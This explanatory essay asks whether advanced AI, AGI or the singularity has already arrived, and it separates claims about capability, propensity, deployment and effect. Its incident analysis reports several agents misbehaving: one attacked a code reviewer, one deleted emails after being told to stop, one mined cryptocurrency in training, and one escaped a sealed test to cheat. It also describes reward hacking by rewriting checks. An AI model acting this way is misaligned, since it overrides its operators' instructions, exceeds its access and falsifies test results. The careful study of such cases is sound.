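# Is advanced AI already here? How to tell current capability from a coming threat

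## What people mean by "AI is already here"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people would otherwise use their own intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. "Advanced" AI has no fixed definition. People use the word for the most capable current systems, and also for systems that some researchers fear but nobody has built yet. In 2026 a chip company's chief executive, a machine-learning professor and several magazines each announced that some form of advanced AI was already here. They meant different things, so evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

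### Models and agents

Most of these announcements concern what researchers call general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, defines it as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialized function. Such AI is built around a model, a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. The program processes huge amounts of text, images or other data, and when its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make later outputs more accurate. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word of a passage. Developers then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many recent models also write out intermediate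 steps before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science.

Nobody writes down a model's behavior in advance, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it can do, and tests miss some abilities.

An AI agent takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, such as opening web pages, running commands and sending messages, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) names this as the one important difference from earlier models, because an agent's actions directly affect the systems it connects to. The software around the model, called its harness, passes the goal to the model, carries out the command that the model writes, feeds back the result and repeats until the job is done or somebody stops it. The harness can greatly affect how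 well a model performs. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation, which runs a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), the model reached 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the foundation's standard one.

### From general intelligence to takeover

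Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability, but there is no agreement on a more precise definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described it as systems generally smarter than humans. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, defined AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) compares this with a stricter definition common among researchers, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

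Part of the trouble is that the term "AGI" covers two scales, generality and level of ability. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares about generality can date AGI years earlier than someone who cares about level, even if they agree on all the facts.

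Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The researchers who pursued AGI in the 1990s expected it to lead to superintelligence because they saw nothing special about the human level, which one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls "an arbitrary point". Musser reports that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence.

In its wide sense, "loss of control" means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them, whether briefly or permanently. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term more narrowly, for severe cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that keeps deleting its owner's email for some minutes after she tells it to stop fits the wide sense but is far less severe than the narrow one requires. The report also distinguishes a passive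 kind, in which no system resists anyone but people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

A takeover goes further still, because AI systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. Every takeover involves a lasting loss of control, but control can also be lost for good without a takeover. For example, a rogue copy of a model might run for years on a server that nobody finds and have no power over anything.

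### Five things that may be "here"

The first is a level of ability. On September 6, 2026 Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", crediting GPT-6 Astra.

Others mean that people have already lost some control over AI. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a March 27 Fortune commentary by a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, bases that claim on three incidents involving AI agents in three weeks.

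A third group means that AI is already causing harm without going rogue. In October 2026, The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* pointed to AI that armies use to kill people and that does exactly what humans order.

The simplest of the five meanings is that people already use AI every day. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, put the number of people using general-purpose AI in their daily lives at almost a billion.

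Finally, some speakers mean that a process has begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a July 25 podcast, according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote much the same on X. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes the singularity as the point past which people can no longer predict or control how technology develops. In the usual account, AI reaches that point by improving itself faster and faster. Saying that this process has begun is partly a claim about the future, even in the present tense, because it implies where the process will lead.

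Any of the five could be true while the other four were false. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that matches an educated adult at every mental task, tests it for a week on a locked computer, and then switches it off for good. AGI has arrived, but nobody uses it, it has hurt no one, its makers never lost control of it, and it has set nothing in motion. Loss of control doesn't require great ability. A clumsy agent could be out of control for twenty minutes, copying worthless files after its owner ordered it to stop, until she cut the power.

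AI can do harm without general intelligence, disobedience or many users, since one army with a narrow program is enough. Spell-checkers spread to offices everywhere, and nobody suspected they were generally intelligent. A self-reinforcing process of improvement could start in a few laboratories, with systems below human level, and do no damage for years. In Sam Altman's version of this process, people remain in charge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts the gradual change that Altman described in a 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", with the unmistakable break that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted.

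The five are logically independent, but in practice they may well reinforce one another. For example, a more capable agent may be given more work and wider permissions, and so have more chances to do damage. That is a further claim about causes, and it needs separate evidence.

People also confuse these meanings because they can cite the same event as an example of several of them. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Musk's remark about the singularity was a reply to a post that listed this incident among recent advances in AI. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, took it as a sign that humans are starting to lose control of AI.

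### Capability, propensity, deployment and effect

Whichever meaning a speaker has in mind, four facts about a system each need their own evidence. Capability is what the system can do when tested well, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. Deployment means putting it to real work, for the public or inside the company that built it. An effect is a measured change in the world that its use causes. The *International AI Safety Report* organizes its discussion of loss of control around the first three. A system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

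A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, shows all four. It reads a software project, edits its files and runs the code to see whether it works.

A tester can measure an AI agent's capability by giving it several hundred bugs that programmers have already fixed, then running each project's automated tests to see which of the agent's repairs work. The success rate measures how well that agent, in that harness, fixes bugs of that kind.

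Now suppose the agent cannot find the bug. It may report that it failed, or it may rewrite the automatic check so that the check passes and the bug stays, a kind of shortcut that researchers call reward hacking. The agent can do both, so its score on fixing bugs doesn't show which it is more likely to do. To find out, a tester has to give it many bugs it cannot find, without mentioning cheating, and count how often it does each. One of Krueger's incidents raises the same question outside a test. After a software engineer rejected code that an agent had submitted, the agent published an attack on him. Any chatbot can write an attack on request, so an investigator would have to establish that no person had told the agent to write this one before calling it evidence of a propensity.

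None of that shows how many programmers run the agent, or what they let it access. One firm may allow it only to suggest edits that a person must approve, while another gives it the password to the live customer database. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies these differences by how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. Evidence on these questions comes from usage logs, surveys and companies' own records, which a laboratory score can't replace.

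The last thing to establish is the agent's effect, meaning whether the firm ships better software sooner than it would have without it. Measuring this requires a comparison, for instance with similar teams that work without an agent, and the measured gain tends to be smaller in more realistic settings. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of AI assistance on many kinds of task, which found productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled studies and 15 to 30% in most experiments at real workplaces, with outliers at both ends. Gains on tasks don't necessarily change the number of jobs. National studies in Denmark and the United States, both from before 2026, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, although other research found falling demand for younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

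The five meanings need different mixes of these four kinds of evidence. Huang's claim is about capability, everyday use is about deployment only, and harm is about effects. A claim that control has slipped needs evidence mainly about propensity, but also about what the system could do and what its operators had connected it to. A claim about the singularity needs the same measurement repeated over time, because a single measurement can't show a process.

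### Earlier uses of the phrase

The best-known claim of this type is that the future is already here, just not very evenly distributed. People credit the line to the science-fiction novelist William Gibson, but its origin is unclear. An interviewer for Scientific American quoted it to Gibson and dated it to 1999, which is too late. O'Toole (2010), in *Modern Proverb*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the Seattle Times of April 3, 1994, where Steven Spenser quoted Gibson as saying that the future "has arrived". Fred Shapiro, also on the list, had found an Australian newspaper from June 1995 that credited Doug Kalish instead. The quotation site WIST lists the earliest reference as 1992 and the original use as unconfirmed.

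Gibson certainly said it at some point. In the comments under *Famous quotes from nowhere*, a 2004 post on the blog Crooked Timber, the journalist Andrew Brown copied out his March 2000 interview with Gibson for a London newspaper. In it, Gibson expresses the thought in his own words and follows it with a sentence that people seldom quote: "There is no arrival point." In another version in the same thread, Gibson introduces the remark with "As I've said many times", so he had probably been saying it for years before anyone recorded where.

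Gibson was talking about how widely technology has spread, which is the everyday-use meaning, and his description fits AI well. The *International AI Safety Report* puts adoption at over half the working-age population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and under 10% in many poorer economies.

AI researchers long resisted saying that machines had reached human intelligence. When programs learned to beat people at chess and Go, Musser recalls, the field redefined human intelligence to exclude them. But in a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. People have also come to describe the singularity as closer. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed the idea in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge described it as "coming" in a 1993 essay, Kurzweil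 described it as "near" in a 2005 book, and by 2026 Altman described being "in" it.

People who made the "already" claim in 2026 were arguing against opposite opponents. Krueger, who wants a global halt to advanced AI development before something worse follows, wrote that rogue AI was "no longer hypothetical" in reply to those who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction. Six months later, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe, because the damage is visible now.

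## Restating a claim so that evidence can settle it

Evidence can't settle whether advanced AI is already here until the claim is specific enough to check by observation. A checkable claim specifies which system does what, how reliably, under what conditions and by what date, as well as what observation would count against it.

### From slogan to checkable claim

One checkable version of "AI can do a bookkeeper's job" is that by June 30, 2027, a named agent, in its standard harness and without human help, will prepare a month's accounts for 100 small firms, and an auditor who doesn't know who prepared them will find no serious errors in at least 95 sets. If six or more sets contain serious errors, the claim is false. Naming the agent prevents a defender from answering that failure by pointing to a different agent, and giving a success rate prevents a single clean set of accounts from confirming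 the claim. This version is narrower than the original because it leaves out chasing late invoices and calming down clients, and anyone who restates a claim should disclose such omissions.

A claim with a date can still be too vague for evidence to settle. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". That deadline passed in 2023, but two people who agree on every fact about that year can disagree about whether Vinge was right, because the "means" might be a working design or just fast enough chips, and "superhuman" might cover one field or all of them.

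A claim can also be easy to settle but irrelevant to what AI can do now. In July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made an announcement, but the company could announce AGI without having it, or have it and not announce it.

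### Five status levels

A checkable claim also needs a status level, which records how far the thing has got.

| Status level | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for | Somebody has given reasons to expect it | Premises that others can examine one by one |
| Shown in a test | A system did it in a setting that testers built | A description of the setting, and the number of attempts and successes |
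| Happened outside a test | It occurred at least once where nobody had staged it | Logs or witnesses, and grounds for thinking that the system did it and not a person |
| In regular use | People rely on it routinely or, for unwanted behavior, it keeps recurring | Counts over a stated period, and the number of occasions on which it could have happened |
| Measured effect at scale | It has changed something for many people | A comparison with what would have happened without it |

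A claim can skip levels. An agent may do something in the world before any tester thinks to look for it, and millions of people may use a product for years before anyone measures its effect. The label "argued for" means that a claim rests on argument rather than observation. Such a claim can still be well founded. Engineers design reactors to withstand accidents that have never happened, because they have good reasons to think that such accidents could happen.

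### Krueger's three incidents

Krueger's March commentary moves quickly from three incidents to a general conclusion: "One incident is a curiosity. Three in three weeks is a pattern." Each incident needs restating on its own before anyone can judge the pattern.

The first began when an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Willison thought the account was running on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into an agent. The restated claim is that in February 2026 one OpenClaw agent published an attack on a man who had rejected its code, and that no person told it to.

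Nobody disputes that the post appeared, and it did so outside a test. The claim that nobody ordered it has been argued for but not established. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the agent's deployer as unknown. 404 Media refers to an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people had been posing as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A full log of the owner's instructions could settle whether anyone ordered the post.

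In the second incident, Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI do what people intend, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her main one, it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted and calls the event a malfunction, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete them.

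In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that her large inbox reached the limit on how much text the model could hold at once, so the software compressed the earlier part of the session and her instruction was lost. That would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but it doesn't by itself explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. Krueger adds that the agent later admitted breaking the rule, but a model can write a plausible admission without having any record of why it acted. The restated claim is that, outside a test, one agent deleted emails against its owner's instruction and continued until she intervened by hand.

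Krueger's third case is ROME, an agent that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was building. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported on March 7 that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the researchers first attributed the security alerts to an ordinary fault, such as a badly configured firewall or an outside intruder. But the alerts continued over several runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the suspicious traffic matched the periods when the agent was running code. Tom's Hardware notes that mining was neither requested in the prompts nor required for the tasks.

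The matching times are good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's activity, though they don't show why it mined. Krueger says this too. Classifying the incident as "shown in a test" would be misleading, because nobody staged it and the agent diverted real processors. But it happened during a developer's training runs, so it can't show how often released products do such things.

The three weeks in Krueger's sentence are roughly the time over which the stories came out. The database dates the attack on Shambaugh to February 11. ROME's mining made the news 24 days later, but it had happened earlier. To show a pattern in the agents' behavior, Krueger would need to know how many agents were running and how often similar incidents had happened before.

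How much of the headline is supported depends on what "rogue" means. If it means that agents sometimes do damage their operators forbade or never requested, the incidents with Yue and ROME show that rogue AI was here by March 2026. Krueger also writes of "AIs turning against humans", but the incidents give little support for that. Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction, and nobody knows why ROME mined cryptocurrency. The attack on Shambaugh looks the most hostile, but a person may have ordered it. Krueger argues that an AI takeover is getting nearer by the day, and three incidents without a rate don't raise that claim to a higher level of evidence.

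### Musk and Altman on the singularity

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Musk's fullest version of the claim: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." The first sentence would be checkable if he listed the things. The second doesn't specify a system, a threshold or what would count against it. Altman's remark has the same gaps. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains it as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but it quotes Altman saying only that "we're actually in the moment" that he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change is gradual, as Altman believes, people could treat each new ability as another sign of it.

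The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of these executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions. People can still switch AI off, so technology hasn't accelerated beyond their control. They haven't merged with machines in the way Kurzweil predicted. No one has built the machine that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, which would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity. To test Good's definition, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and judged that AI could do at most two.

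Testing an undefined claim against every plausible definition is a good approach, because if the claim fails on all of them, it doesn't matter which one the speaker meant. But Marcus's "no matter how you slice it" covers only the definitions he tried, and Altman's gradual version isn't among them. The count of two also dates from July 2026, before OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics that September, so somebody should repeat the count.

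Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the claim on different grounds. They take two conditions from Vinge, that the machine repeatedly improves itself and that its intelligence exceeds ours. On the first, they argue that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing from what it does. This test is so demanding that an AI system that designed and trained its own successor would fail it if its own weights never changed. On the second, they argue that human and machine intelligence are too different to rank. If they are right, no evidence could ever show that the second condition was met, so the lack of such evidence today doesn't count against Altman's claim.

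The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice the moment the singularity arrived. In remarks to Business Insider, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole. The traveler crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which return is impossible, and everything seems the same as before. So ordinary daily life doesn't show that the singularity hasn't come, and an executive's sense of history doesn't show that it has. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that progress on an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Measurement may still work, just as an astronomer who knows a black hole's mass can calculate where its horizon lies.

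A testable claim has to describe something measurable. Axios defines full recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. One could turn that into the claim that by December 31, 2028, AI agents at a named laboratory will have produced three models in a row, choosing the research questions and judging the results themselves. Each model would have to take less time to build than the last and beat it on tests that outsiders set in advance. The claim fails if staff still choose the questions or correct the results, or if build times don't shrink.

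The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone can set them before the results come in. By Axios' account, the present-tense version was false in the summer of 2026, because people still selected research goals and validated results. At Anthropic, for example, AI wrote more than 80% of the code for AI systems, but developers had to check it line by line (Der Spiegel, 2026).

### Common slips

Claims often change meaning between the evidence and the conclusion, and supporters and skeptics both let this happen.

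One mistake is to generalize from a single model to "AI". Two of Krueger's three agents apparently ran on OpenClaw, and Yue blamed the way her agent's memory was compressed. Fixing that software might remove the fault without changing any model, so the incident can't support a claim about AI systems in general. A skeptic makes the same mistake by concluding that AI is useless after seeing one free chatbot make a silly error.

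Changing "can" to "does" turns a claim about capability into one about deployment or effects. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public tends to read rising test scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. Careful discussions can make the same mistake. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. The discussion that followed included a proposed bet on whether employment in those fields would fall by 5%. If employers were slow to adopt a system that could do the work, the definition might be met even though employment had not fallen enough to win the bet.

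The most important mistake in claims about takeover is moving from "could" to "will". Krueger writes that rogue agents "could" cause damage, then a few paragraphs later that takeover is getting closer every day. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he and Wiblin (2026) put the chance of takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. They also say that AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Merging those statements into "a 50% chance of takeover in 2027" drops the condition from the first and adds a probability to the second.

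Krueger also treats "not yet" as something close to "never". He notes that researchers still don't understand how AI systems work after a decade of trying, and concludes that we shouldn't expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future. Ten years of failure is some evidence that a problem is hard, but little evidence about what far more money would do. Skeptics make the same mistake when they treat a low score as a permanent limit. On July 24, 2026 the best model scored 30.2% on the ARC Prize foundation's puzzles, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored more than double that, even in the foundation's standard harness. Marcus avoids this mistake by predicting that superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, which sets a date by which he could be wrong.

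The last mistake is to swap a weak sense of a term for a strong one. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said it wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously. A year later, in *The Beginning of All At Once*, Andrew Hornstra (2026) reasoned that if Anthropic's model Claude had helped to build a better Claude, an early form of recursive self-improvement had arrived. In that weak sense, it had arrived long before. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that programmers have always used tools, such as compilers, to make better tools. A large and growing contribution from AI would be new, and outsiders have begun to measure it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in November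 2026, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists among its references.

### Claims without a sharp line

Some claims are hard to restate this way because their terms have no exact boundary. That isn't always a fault, since a speaker can leave the middle vague and still describe a clear case at each end. Noon and midnight are different even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. Similarly, the lack of a sharp line between a spell-checker and superintelligence doesn't mean that we already have superintelligence or that the word is meaningless.

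"We are in the singularity" may be a claim about an era, like saying in 1780 that Britain had entered an industrial age. An observer then could have had good reasons for saying so but no way to prove it, and historians still argue about when that age began. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis spoke more cautiously of standing in its "foothills". Marcus calls that safer, and it is, partly because it commits Hassabis to less, since the foothills could still be a long way from the singularity itself.

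Someone who makes such a claim can still say what later evidence would change their mind. If AI research in 2031 is moving no faster than it did in 2026, Altman ought to concede that July 2026 wasn't the moment.

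## Testing the claim that general intelligence has arrived

The claim that AGI has arrived is easier to test than a claim about an era, because some of the people who argue over it have defined the term. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes the most careful case that AGI has arrived. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. The paper appeared seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so its case rests on weaker models.

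### The case for arrival

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and refine it by requiring breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains breadth as ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within them. The definition doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It also doesn't require an AGI to think like people or surpass them.

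The comparison is with one person, which matters a lot because a model that knows less topology than a topologist and less law than a judge may still know more of both than almost anyone alive. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar argument in 2023. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared that year's language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later computer outdid it.

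Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that we should judge whether a machine has general intelligence the way we judge each other, by behavior. If a stranger solves an unfamiliar geometry problem, explains her steps and finds the mistake in yours, you conclude that she understands geometry, because that explains her behavior better than luck or memorized answers would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. No single test can settle whether a machine has general intelligence, but evidence accumulates across many tests.

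The paper sorts that evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. The paper argues that leading models have passed the lower two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

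### Whether behavior is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the article, objected that a large enough look-up table could pass any test conducted through a keyboard. The table would list every possible conversation up to a given point, with a sensible reply beside each, and a simple program would find the right row. Nobody would call that intelligent, so intelligence must involve more than producing the right output.

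Maudlin is right about that, but it only slightly weakens the argument of Chen and colleagues, who use behavior as evidence of intelligence and don't need to claim that intelligence consists of behavior. A table covering an hour of conversation would be larger than the visible universe, so a machine that fits in a building and keeps up such a conversation can't plausibly be looking up its replies. Maudlin says that size is irrelevant, citing language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be quite small and still produce mostly good output. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute.

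He makes a better argument with an analogy to fake fruit. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree. If they learned that many skilled people had spent years making convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, developers train language models on human writing to produce more text like it, so humanlike text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This seems to me the strongest of the objections, so the standard of evidence should be higher. Success on problems that could not have been in the training data would help, as would studies of the model's inner workings.

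Both kinds of evidence exist. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites research that traced circuits inside language models that detect a new pattern in a prompt and continue it. This ability is hard to explain by stored text alone.

Vannacci (2026) objects more strongly in *AI and the human mind*, a letter Nature printed in reply. He argues that the article compares people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Scientists don't fully understand how the mind produces behavior, so they can't explain that behavior without appealing to intelligence. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of what they do. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behavior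 that this mechanism can't fully account for.

That requirement is too strong. Next-token prediction explains how training adjusts a model's weights, but it doesn't explain how the trained model solves a particular equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explain every human action by the firing of neurons, people will still be intelligent, yet they would fail Vannacci's test. He could exempt people by arguing that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, but then machines would fail by definition. The only part of his asymmetry that survives is Maudlin's point about the apples, that knowing how a thing came about affects how much we can infer from its behavior.

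### Goals, bodies and learning

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals. They reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this reply much too hasty. Perhaps a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. An oracle might then be intelligent without being generally intelligent, so the example doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without autonomy.

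Conner is right that the example doesn't settle the question. But he adds that, on this view, language models could never in principle become generally intelligent, and that doesn't follow for a model working inside a harness. The ARC Prize foundation's puzzles come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the aim and revise its plan as it goes. Astra does this well, although working out the aim of a game someone else set is still different from taking up a goal unprompted.

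The authors respond to the objection that AI lacks a body by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story finds their position inconsistent, because they define AGI by what humans can do but call it anthropocentric bias when critics count the tasks for which humans use their bodies. The authors could fix this by limiting the definition to mental tasks. Knowledge that nobody writes down is a harder problem. One commenter on Leiter Reports says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter's explanation is that the models learned from written opinions, and judges often leave some of their reasons out of what they write.

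Critics also object that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while a model needs vast amounts of data. The article answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. This answer works only if AGI is defined by what a system can do, rather than by how efficiently it learns. Another reader compares the article's reasoning to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, matching its path to a bird's and claiming to have achieved flight. He suggests comparing machines with humans on equal energy and space, which is reasonable to measure but is a different question from what machines can already do.

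The case therefore holds for broad competence at a level many individual people don't reach, but it is weaker for calling that competence AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The change matters because "artificial general intelligence" is tied to thresholds and forecasts that "general intelligence" isn't.

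### The argument that AGI is impossible

Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence. They describe human intelligence as a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, whose behavior keeps changing with its surroundings and never settles into a fixed statistical pattern. They argue that mathematics can't model such a system well enough to reproduce what it does, and that a computer can run only what mathematics can express.

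Even if both premises are true, the conclusion requires a third, that a machine can match human performance only by modeling the human nervous system. Aircraft fly without modeling a bird's muscles. A defender might answer that engineers knew what flight was, whereas nobody can specify intelligence precisely enough to build it some other way. But developers of language models never wrote such a specification; they set up a training process and tested the resulting models.

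The argument also led to a testable prediction. In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith held that, for mathematical reasons, nobody could program a machine to master the variety of human dialogue, so a computer couldn't pass Turing's test. GPT-4.5's result counts against them. They could fairly reply that the judges had only five minutes, and that keeping up a relationship over months is much harder. But that reply protects the theory by narrowing what it rules out, and gives no reason to think it won't have to be narrowed again.

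### How rival definitions set the bar

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. In the Charter's definition, "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Much valuable work is also physical, including nursing and construction, so a system that only operates computers may never meet the definition if it is read literally.

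*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale that measures performance separately from generality, which it defines as ability across a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, and thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. On this scale, a weak form of AGI had arrived by 2023, so whether a claim that AGI is here holds up depends on which level the speaker means.

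Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a stricter standard, requiring AGI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test scores, and adapted tests designed for people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

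| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognizing words, understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
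| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and retaining it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

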